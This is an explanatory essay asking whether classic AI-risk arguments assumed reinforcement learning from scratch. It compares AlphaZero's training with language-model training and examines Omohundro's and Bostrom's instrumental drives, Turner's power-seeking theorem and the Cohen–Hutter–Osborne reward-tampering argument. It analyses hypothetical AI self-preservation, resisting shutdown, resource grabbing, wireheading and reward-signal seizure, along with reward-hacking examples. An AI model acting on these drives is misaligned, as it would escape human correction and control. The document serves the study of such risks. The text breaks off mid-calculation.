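# Whether classic AI risk arguments assumed reinforcement learning from scratch

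## Reinforcement learning from scratch and on top of a language model

The best-known arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity were developed before modern language models existed, by Stephen Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. They describe machines that pursue some goal without limit, and that gather resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal. Critics reply that this describes one particular kind of machine, which learns by trial and error from a numerical score, with no human examples to copy, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Today's models learned first by imitating human text. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), infers that their goals should roughly resemble human ones, and adds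 that they do not appear to be maximizers of any kind. The researcher Alex Turner is harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he describes many of the classic arguments as "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution".

If the critics are right, much of the case for worry does not apply to the models that companies are building. But those companies now follow imitation training with trial-and-error training, and the same AI Frontiers commentary warns that this second phase may make models more like the AI systems described in the older arguments. Whether it can do this depends on what those arguments described, and therefore on how the two kinds of training work.

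### Policies, rewards and planning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The policy is the rule that turns the system's observations into actions. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how probable each action is. Many systems also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. This is useful because reward often comes late. A chess game, for example, yields one result after perhaps eighty moves, but a value function can estimate that result at move twelve.

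Some RL is model-free, which means that the system has no means of predicting where its actions lead. The simplest version, the policy gradient, tries an action, looks at the reward and shifts the weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Actions that did better than average become more probable in similar situations, and actions that did worse become less probable. Nothing in the method makes the finished network compare possible futures before it acts.

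RL with planning adds a model of the environment, which can be as simple as the rules of chess, and uses it to look ahead when choosing an action. This difference matters to the dispute because a later note on Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. The essay argues that training on reward should not be expected to produce a system that seeks reward.

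### How AlphaZero learned

In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. DeepMind then extended the design to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero's training loop, which AlphaZero kept with small changes.

1. The loop begins with a network whose weights are random. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, p, and a single number, v, which estimates how the game will end.
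2. The program plays against itself. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation walks down the tree and at every fork takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far beneath that move. U is a bonus that rises with the network's own probability for the move and falls with the number of earlier visits, so that the search also tries promising moves it has neglected. At the end of the branch the network evaluates the new position, and the search averages the result into every move along the path.
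3. The visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from these.
4. When the game ends, the rules supply the reward z: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw.
5. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value estimate towards the real result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The next games use the new weights.

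AlphaZero keeps improving because its search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to imitate the search, which plays somewhat better than it does, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. AlphaZero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search rather than people.

AlphaGo Zero's first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had passed AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero trained for roughly 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion conventional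 program, after 4 hours. These times are for a very large system, in which 5,000 of Google's specialized chips generated the practice games.

The AlphaGo Zero team also compared self-play with learning from people. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues took this as a hint that self-play had found a strategy different in kind from human play.

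That is the root of the "alien optimizer" image, though the evidence is more mixed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the work, reports that AlphaZero rediscovered and frequently played each of the twelve most common human chess openings. Some human chess knowledge comes from the game itself, and a learner with no human data can discover it too. AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on RL and games, notes that the chess network cannot play Go well.

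### How developers make a language model

A current language model goes through several kinds of training. In his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Nathan Lambert uses Yann LeCun's 2016 analogy, in which prediction is the cake, supervised learning is the icing, and RL is the cherry.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. Suppose the text includes "I'm cold, so I'm going to put on my coat". After reading as far as "my", the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make "coat" more probable. The network takes no action here, and no score depends on consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly finds no explicit notion of reward maximization in this stage, but argues that the people who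 wrote the text had goals, so a model that imitates them imitates agents. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works mainly on brain-like RL systems, uses a similar sentence in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). He says that completing the sentence is not yet pursuing a goal, but that once the model has tools, the expectations behind that completion can become goal-seeking actions.

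Supervised fine-tuning uses the same method on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, the prompt "Explain opportunity cost in economics" is paired with a good explanation, which the network learns to produce token by token. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitative learning, meaning the model learns to produce what its training examples contain. The human-text prior is the spread of behaviour that these two stages leave in a model before any RL begins.

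RL from human feedback (RLHF) can use the same prompt, but the language model writes its own answers. Because there is no answer key for a good explanation of opportunity cost, developers collect human ratings of answers and usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. If the reward model scores one answer 0.8 and the language model's other attempts average 0.5, the update makes that answer's tokens more probable.

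RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the ratings with an automatic check. In Lambert's example, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its reasoning and a final answer, a program extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer is 77. For a programming task, the check can be a unit test, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. An episode for a coding agent is longer. The model might receive a repository with a bug, then run commands, read their output and edit files over dozens of steps before a test suite determines the reward. Lambert cautions that the sharp distinction between RLHF and RLVR is a simplification for teaching, since developers now mix several kinds of reward.

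AlphaZero could start from scratch partly because when two random players play Go, one of them wins, so even the first game provides something to learn from. A random network given a hard mathematics problem would produce gibberish and score zero on every attempt, and when all attempts score the same, the formula above gives no update. Lambert reports that developers commonly select problems the model already solves about 20 to 80 per cent of the time. He adds that, according to several sources, RL for reasoning became workable only with base models (models fresh from pretraining) from about 2024 onwards. Despite its name, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, also started from a pretrained model. Its developers skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied RL directly to the base model.

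Some of this training may not deserve the name "reinforcement learning". *RL in Name Only?* argues that, in the usual mathematical set-up, the method reduces to supervised learning filtered by outcome. That set-up treats the model's situation as just the text so far and gives each token an equal share of the final reward. In tests on arithmetic and number puzzles, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own successful and failed attempts did about as well as the RL algorithm. The result applies better to single questions than to agents, because a coding agent's context fills up with the output of commands, which the model did not write and has to react to.

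### Four assumptions in one phrase

"RL from scratch" means, strictly, RL that starts from random weights and uses no human examples. In arguments about risk the phrase usually brings more with it, and four assumptions are worth separating:

- Blank start: the system learns without any human data.
- Reward-only goals: reward is the sole source of whatever the system pursues.
- Explicit planning: the system searches for actions that score well on an objective.
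- Continued learning: the system goes on learning while it acts.

DeepMind's own programs show that a system can plan explicitly without having learned from scratch, or learn from scratch and then play without explicit planning. The AlphaGo versions of 2015 and 2016 began with a network trained on human expert moves, refined it with policy-gradient RL, and then added tree search. Their order of training is closer to a modern language model's than AlphaZero's is. AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch, and with its search switched off it plays whichever move the network rates highest. Silver and colleagues measured this version at 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, against 5,185 for the full program, which had the same weights and training history. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning three games in four.

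The table compares AlphaZero with two language models. One is a chatbot like the ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022, made with pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The other is a 2026 coding agent, which has also had long RLVR training with tools.

| | AlphaZero | 2022-style chatbot | 2026 coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank start | Yes | No | No |
| Reward-only goals | Yes: the game result | No: human text first, then ratings | No: human text first, then ratings and tests |
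| Explicit planning | Yes: tree search before each move | No built-in search | No built-in search, but it writes and revises plans |
| Continued learning | In training only | No | Normally no, though it can keep notes |

AlphaZero does not meet one of the four conditions. Its weights changed constantly during self-play, but DeepMind used fully trained networks in the matches against Stockfish. An argument about a machine that keeps rewriting its own goals after deployment therefore describes something that neither AlphaZero nor chatbots do.

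Planning is the hardest feature to compare. AlphaZero's search is a separate part of the program that anyone can inspect. One commenter on Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* holds that such a search maximizes reward directly, while the network beside it only supplies learned rules of thumb. A coding agent built on a language model has no separate search component, but it does list options in text, try one, read the error message and go back. This may be a search for actions that pass the tests, or a habit learned from programmers who work that way, and we can't tell which from the transcript alone.

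A language model can also behave badly without RL. Byrnes cites Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says was trained by imitation alone and was plainly misaligned, but with "a very human flavor of craziness". His source for the training history is another user's comment, so the example depends on that comment being accurate. A system can thus lack all four properties and still cause trouble, though not for the reasons the older arguments gave.

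The table also shows how the training of reasoning models differs from AlphaZero's, which AI Frontiers calls "very similar". Both reward success on an automatic check, but RLVR starts from a network pretrained on human text and doesn't need a tree search to generate its training data. More RLVR can give reward a larger part in shaping what a model pursues, but the model still won't have started from scratch. How much that matters depends on whether a given argument requires a blank start.

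## Instrumental drives and the premises behind them

The claim that almost any goal would lead an AI system to protect itself and gather resources comes mainly from two papers, and neither explains how the system learned. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) both start with a system that already has a goal and is good at choosing actions that serve it, then derive the instrumental drives it would have. An instrumental drive is a tendency to seek something, such as survival, because it helps with many different final goals, which are goals the system pursues for their own sake.

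### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the edited transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, predicts that without careful design a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He adds, "I don't care whether it is built from neural nets" or from theorem provers, genetic algorithms or something else. In the paper's abstract, he expects the drives to appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" unless designers explicitly counteract them.

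His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A system that can change its own software or hardware gains from doing so, because a faster algorithm improves everything it does afterwards. It also has reason to study itself first, since a careless change could damage its goals permanently.
2. Later versions of the system will change themselves too. To keep those changes in the service of its present goals, the system needs a clear statement of them. Omohundro expects this to take the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.
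3. The system protects that function. If someone persuaded a book-loving machine to value burning books, it would go on to work against everything it now pursues.
4. It protects itself, because a chess robot plays no more chess once someone has switched it off.
5. It acquires space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. Nothing in a goal like chess gives it a reason to care whom it harms in the process.

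Omohundro supports the second step with a theorem from economics. An agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, and an agent with inconsistent choices can lose resources for nothing. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling and never end up better off. Competitors punish only the inconsistencies they can currently exploit, but a machine that inspects itself could look for all of them. In the limit, he argues, it would behave as a perfectly rational economic agent.

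Steps 4 and 5 require the robot to plan, but not to have learned from scratch. Its programmers might have written its strategy by hand, trained it on human games, or used self-play as DeepMind did. In each case, it has a reason to prevent shutdown if it can foresee that shutdown means fewer games and if it is consequentialist, meaning that it picks actions by their expected effect on the outcomes it pursues. AlphaZero doesn't meet these conditions, because its search covers only moves on a board and can't represent its own shutdown.

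The goal doesn't have to come from reward either. Omohundro warns against giving a robot the goal of a high number in the register that counts its wins, a design that resembles a reward maximizer. That robot could stop playing and increase the number directly, which wouldn't help a robot whose goal is to win actual games.

The consistency argument requires a stronger premise. Omohundro claims that almost every sufficiently powerful system will "converge on a particular architecture" through learning and self-improvement. This assumes a strong form of continued learning, in which the system keeps rewriting itself, unlike a released language model. Developers' training may make each new model more consistent than the last, but that is a factual claim about training and doesn't follow from a model having a goal. The drive to self-improvement is also disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a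 review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report Salib's objection that a system may regard improvement as a danger if it can't control the goals of its improved successor.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom divides the argument into two parts. One part is his orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a very skilled system could use that skill only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. For the same reason, it doesn't show which goals a training process will tend to produce.

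Bostrom does make one claim about how an AI would be built: "it would be easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values. That was plausible when the alternative was to write human values in code. It is much less obvious if the developer starts with a network that has learned from human text. This premise depends more on the training method than any other in the paper. Bostrom also allows that a digital mind made from a human template might inherit human motives, though he is thinking of brain emulation, a detailed digital copy of a person's brain.

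The philosophers Müller and Cannon object to orthogonality on other grounds. They argue that a superintelligent system would also surpass humans at ethical reasoning, so it would notice that turning people into paperclips is wrong. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system needs some criterion for judging a new goal, and the only one it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to ecosystem preservation would therefore choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually its present one. Häggström describes one exception, in which the maximizer switches because a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip if it refuses and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees.

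This is a good reply for a system with a single, clear final goal. But Häggström says that people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, and that this makes them easier to influence. The same might be true of a trained network, in which case his mechanism would not protect its goals.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He discusses five such aims and qualifies most of them, but later summaries tend to drop the qualifications.

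Self-preservation follows if the final goal extends into the future, because the agent can usually do more for the goal by continuing to exist. For software, Bostrom considers protecting final goals more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some copy with the same goals keeps running. Cognitive enhancement and better technology are useful but take resources, so an agent may at some point have enough of either. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which settles on a rock and then digests part of its own brain.

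The fifth aim, resource acquisition, leads to Bostrom's most alarming conclusion. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, so even an agent with a modest goal may have no natural point at which to stop acquiring them. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use ever more resources to check that it had counted correctly. Bostrom adds that this holds only if no other action has higher expected utility for the agent. He applies the conclusion mainly to a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals, and says that competition between powerful agents could qualify it in ways nobody fully understands.

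Bostrom's basic argument that an agent would try to survive has fewer premises than Omohundro's: the agent has a goal about the future, keeps it long enough to plan, and acts on the instrumental reasons it recognizes. Bostrom doesn't rely on Omohundro's drive towards perfect consistency, because an agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistent beliefs has little reason to put effort into removing them.

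### The power-seeking theorem

Alex Turner, who later criticized many of the classic arguments, was the lead author of their best-known formal version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified statement of it. The setting is a Markov decision problem, the usual mathematical description of an RL task. It consists of a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward R(s) for being in each state s, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as

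Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the highest total reward that any policy can collect starting from s, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes credit for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many different goals.

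"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. It also proves that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of futures tends to be optimal. "Most" here means that if we start with any set of beliefs about the rewards and swap the rewards between states in every permitted way, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the larger set of futures as favour the smaller one.

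For example, suppose a system can move to A, where it is permanently off, or to a junction from which it can reach either B or C and then stay there. Only the reward of the final state matters, and delay does not reduce it. Suppose also that the rewards of A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The rewards can fall in six equally likely orders, and B or C comes first in four of them, so the best policy goes to the junction with probability 2/3. With n end states behind the junction, the probability is n/(n + 1), or about 91 per cent when n is ten. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power formula gives 1/2 for A and 2/3 for the junction.

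That calculation depends on treating the end states alike. Suppose instead that training makes A the best end state in a fraction q of systems, while the rest have random rewards as before. The probability of going to the junction then falls to (1 − q) × 2/3. If training makes B the best end state in that fraction instead, the probability rises to q + (1 − q) × 2/3.

| Distribution of goals | Probability that the junction is best |
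|---|---|
| Independent rewards, same distribution for A, B and C | 2/3 |
| Training makes A best in a quarter of systems | 1/2 |
| Training makes A best in nine tenths of systems | 1/15 |
| Training makes B best in half of systems | 5/6 |
| B and C always have equal rewards, independent of A's | 1/2 |

The theorem is true in every row because it counts relabellings. The count gives a probability only if all relabellings are equally likely, as in the first row. For a real system, the likelihood of each relabelling depends on how the system acquired its goals, which the theorem doesn't account for.

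Nothing in Turner's model learns. The theorem concerns policies that are already optimal for some reward function, and those could have come from RL, imitation or a programmer. The words "reward" and "policy" make it look like a theorem about RL, and an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), partly treated it as one. Thorstad objected that the theorems represent agents with tools from simple RL, as if a system clever enough to overpower humanity were too crude to understand the reasons against doing so. He called this the wise fool problem. The objection works better against the idea that a sophisticated system could be described as perfectly following one reward function. Thorstad's 2026 version no longer lists the wise fool problem among its challenges to the theorem.

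### Thorstad's objections and a reply

Thorstad separates three claims that are often made together: that power may be useful for many goals, that many agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Only the third supports the prediction of catastrophe, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorem establishes it. He says that he would find more money useful for many purposes, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

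Thorstad has three objections to the theorem itself. He argues that it mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, and that an agent can keep its options open without taking everything. He also finds little argument connecting the proof to the conjecture by Turner and his co-authors that optimal agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others when the discount factor γ is close to 1.

The second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. If that is a sound prediction, designers have an easy fix in adding a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what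 it does. The last row of the table shows a small example of this second possibility, because B and C are two states, but if they always have the same value, the junction loses its advantage.

Thorstad's third objection is the most fundamental. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We could swap these numbers, and if we added enough other crimes to the list, most of the possible reassignments would favour a crime. This wouldn't show that the person narrowly escaped being a criminal, because people's values come from upbringing and reflection, which don't assign numbers to outcomes at random. Turner's model doesn't include the process by which a system gets its values, so it can't show that a system with safe values was lucky to get them.

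A defender can concede this last point and argue about training directly. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for having few visibly dry ones, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad considers these failures too small, and the systems too simple, to support a prediction of catastrophe. But Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests that a goal doesn't have to be extreme to be dangerous if nothing else the agent values weighs against further acquisition. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values, and a system that lacked the relevant ones could cause harm even with an ordinary final goal. Dreamland works only if designers know how the system will value the states they put there, and designers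 who knew that would already have solved much of the problem.

This is a serious reply to the claim about degree, but it doesn't establish how often training leaves out the values that matter. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model can state the right considerations, but weaker evidence of what it would do during a long task with tools. Bales and colleagues note that critics have the same difficulty as defenders. Dmitri Gallow, for example, reaches his sceptical results on instrumental convergence by assuming that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, but no developer produces desires that way.

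### Whether the utility maximizer was an assumption

Defenders of the older arguments often say that these arguments don't depend on architecture and that RL agents appeared only as illustrations. Judged against the four assumptions, this claim is largely right as far as RL is concerned.

| Argument | Blank start | Reward-only goals | Explicit planning | Continued learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
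| Survival and resources (Omohundro, Bostrom) | No | No | Yes, at least in effect | No |
| Protection of goals (both) | No | No | Yes, including foresight about its own future goals | No |
| Convergence on a utility maximizer (Omohundro) | No | No | Yes | Yes, as self-modification |
| Orthogonality (Bostrom) | No | No | Part of his definition of intelligence | No |
| Power-seeking theorem (Turner) | No | No, but one reward function must describe the whole goal | Only optimal behaviour, however produced | No |

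Omohundro's argument is less independent of a system's design than his phrase "of any design" suggests. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The argument applies whatever the system is made of, but only if the system behaves this way, and the definition does not settle whether real systems do.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts that a utility maximizer would, for many utility functions, have an interest in controlling nearly everything. But she argues that a system can push towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity to advance it, and she calls such systems pseudo-agents. She imagines a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy reliably for years, but since no part of it searches for new ways to get a tidy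 house, it would have no tendency to acquire a bigger budget or disable its off switch.

Grace also doubts that inconsistent systems reliably become consistent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently and lowers oranges to the level of pears. Its preferences still form a circle, in a slightly different place. She suspects such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but the example shows that self-correction doesn't guarantee Omohundro's end point.

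Researchers disagree about whether anyone will want the more consistent kind of system. Bales and colleagues contrast Joe Carlsmith's view that systems with goals will be better at complex tasks with Eric Drexler's view that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable. Grace thinks customers may prefer systems that stay in their roles, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company by unforeseen means. In one of her scenarios, demand is mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, like the GPT models of the time. That scenario is dated now that companies train coding agents, though these agents may still be far from utility maximizers. Grace doesn't think that distance proves a system is safe, because she counts humans as pseudo-agents too and thinks they resemble utility maximizers closely enough to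 be alarming.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a different criticism in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He objected to predicting a technology by counting its possible designs. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but we shouldn't expect open windows, because engineers select among the designs. He argued that AI developers also select. If they reward a simulated cleaning robot only for removing dust, it will start tearing up cushions, and they will notice long before it becomes superintelligent. Goals and abilities take shape together in training, in his view, so it is misleading to picture a superintelligence that is finished before anyone gives it a goal.

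This is consistent with orthogonality as Bostrom states it, since that thesis concerns only what is possible, but it weakens the step from "most goals would be dangerous" to "the system we build will probably be dangerous". Garfinkel also named cases where selection could fail. The harm done by a bad city plan is harder to see than a torn cushion, so a planning system might look good enough to use while its goals were subtly wrong. He also mentioned that a network might develop a goal of its own during training and conceal it, though he said he didn't understand the intuitions behind that idea very well.

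Grace questions whether a system will pursue any goal consistently enough for the drives to appear, while Garfinkel questions whether its goals will resemble ones drawn at random. Suppose a coding agent can foresee that a shutdown would leave its tests failing. Bostrom's argument implies that it has an instrumental reason to prevent the shutdown, whether or not it was first trained on human text. Whether it acts on that reason depends on how consistently it pursues passing tests and on what else it values, both of which result from its training.

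## Reward maximizers and what training on reward produces

The arguments about instrumental drives take a system's goal as given. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also makes an argument about where a goal might come from, and this one does depend on RL. He writes that methods for solving RL problems "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Such a system, a reward maximizer, aims for a high score regardless of what the designers wanted the score to measure. Bostrom expects that as it becomes more intelligent, it will tend towards wireheading, or taking control of the reward signal itself.

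Turner quotes this passage in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and calls it nonsense. He agrees that RL changes a network in ways that tend to raise its reward, but denies that the network therefore tries to get reward. He blames confusing the two for the thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about power-seeking.

### Bostrom's case against RL

Bostrom makes the claim while discussing how to give a machine values, not as a prediction that developers would build advanced AI with RL. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to his book, lists RL as one of several methods for giving a machine values, alongside writing the values in code and selecting programs by artificial evolution. Bostrom concludes that RL looks unpromising for this purpose because a reward maximizer would adopt the reward signal as its goal, rather than the values that signal was meant to convey.

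Other early writers set RL agents aside. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about a future system with a utility function over states of the world. A footnote excludes the RL agents of the paper's day, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward", for two reasons. Such an agent might hijack its own reward function, and it might never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. This counts against the idea that the older literature took RL agents for granted, although the footnote describes an RL agent's goal as Bostrom does.

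Bostrom holds that view because he thinks training leaves a program's final goal, so far as it has one, unchanged. The algorithms he describes gradually build an evaluation function, as a backgammon program does when it learns to judge positions. He thinks the program learns only which positions are useful for getting reward, even if we might call this learning values. Reward is a particular kind of input from the environment, so an agent that understands its environment well enough will discover that it can produce the input by other means.

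*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) explains why a machine that only wants to press its own reward button could be dangerous. If it took over the world and neutralized everyone who could interfere, it could give itself the maximum reward from then on. The danger comes from the machine protecting its supply of reward, so it depends on the machine caring about reward far into the future.

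### AIXI, a reward maximizer by definition

The clearest example of what Bostrom had in mind is AIXI, an ideal RL agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically around 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, including its rewards. It then takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(q, a),

where the sum runs over those programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and V(q, a) is the total reward that AIXI would collect up to some distant time if q were the true environment and it took action a now and went on choosing by the same rule. Shorter programs count for more. A 10-bit program has four times the weight of a 12-bit one.

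No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them would ever produce an output. But its goal is clear from its definition, in which it chooses each action to maximize expected reward and nothing else.

AIXI normally starts with no human data. If its designers showed it the whole internet before its first action, it could rule out many programs and predict people much better, but it would still choose the action with the highest expected reward. Human data would change its beliefs but not its goal, so the argument doesn't depend on a blank start.

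Turner accepts that AIXI is an exception. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he says it would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no reason to think that real RL training produces anything close to AIXI.

### The assumptions of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Hutter later worked on the wireheading problem. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) start from the premise that a generally intelligent RL agent has an incentive to shortcut its reward sensor. They propose having the agent treat reward as evidence about a utility function it must learn, and constraining its actions to remove the incentive.

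Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that learning a goal from evidence has a problem of its own. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever a person sees it put trash in a can and presses a button. Two hypotheses fit everything the robot has observed. On one, trash in the can is what counts. On the other, the arrival of the button's signal is what counts. Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, since every reward the robot ever receives comes with the signal. The conclusion that an advanced agent would take control of the signal rests on six assumptions, which in plain terms are these:

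1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the goal its designers meant, as against the goal of producing the physical signal.
4. An experiment that separates the two goals costs little whichever of them is correct.
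5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead the robot to test the button. Suppose it earns one reward for every ten steps of collecting trash, but could earn one on every step by pressing the button if the signal is what counts. With 100 steps left, it can expect 10 rewards from collecting trash. If it spends one step on a test press, it can expect 9.9 if trash is what counts and 100 if the signal is. The test raises the expected reward whenever the robot gives the signal hypothesis a probability above about 1 in 900. With two steps left, that threshold rises to about 1 in 19.

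Under the last two assumptions, a successful test leads to catastrophe. People would want to stop the robot and use the same resources for other things, so they become its opponents in the game described in the sixth assumption. Under the fifth, a way to win probably exists if the robot can do enough different things. A chess program can only choose moves, so it doesn't meet that condition.

Training the agent on human text first matters most for the third assumption, but less than we might expect. A robot that has read a great deal knows that people want the trash put away. It also knows that its reward comes from a button, and if it is trying to predict reward, the second fact is more useful. Human text could help by giving the robot a goal other than reward, but then it would no longer be the agent in the argument.

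Cohen and colleagues study an agent that is already planning towards a learned goal. They discuss several ways to avoid their conclusion, though with concerns about each. One is myopia, which makes the agent plan only for the near future. Another is imitation learning. A system that does what a person would probably do, without calculating which action brings the most reward, doesn't fit their description of the agent either. Their argument leaves open whether RL on a neural network produces a planner that aims at reward.

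### Turner's objection and one step of REINFORCE

Turner thinks training on reward generally does not produce reward optimizers. He proposes using that term only for agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A robot that puts trash away and collects a lot of reward doesn't qualify unless it would also leave the trash where it is if it could get the reward that way.

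His reason is the way reward enters the calculation. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simple policy gradient with a learning rate α and a baseline b, such as the average reward. It changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a|s).

PPO, a later refinement that developers have often used to train language models, works similarly. In this formula the reward r only scales the adjustment, so the network doesn't have to receive r as an input or represent it anywhere.

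For example, suppose the robot can either collect trash, for a reward of 1, or press the button, for a reward of 10. Its policy has one adjustable number for each action, and each action's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Both numbers start at 0, so the two actions are equally likely at first. Suppose also that α = 0.4 and b = 0.

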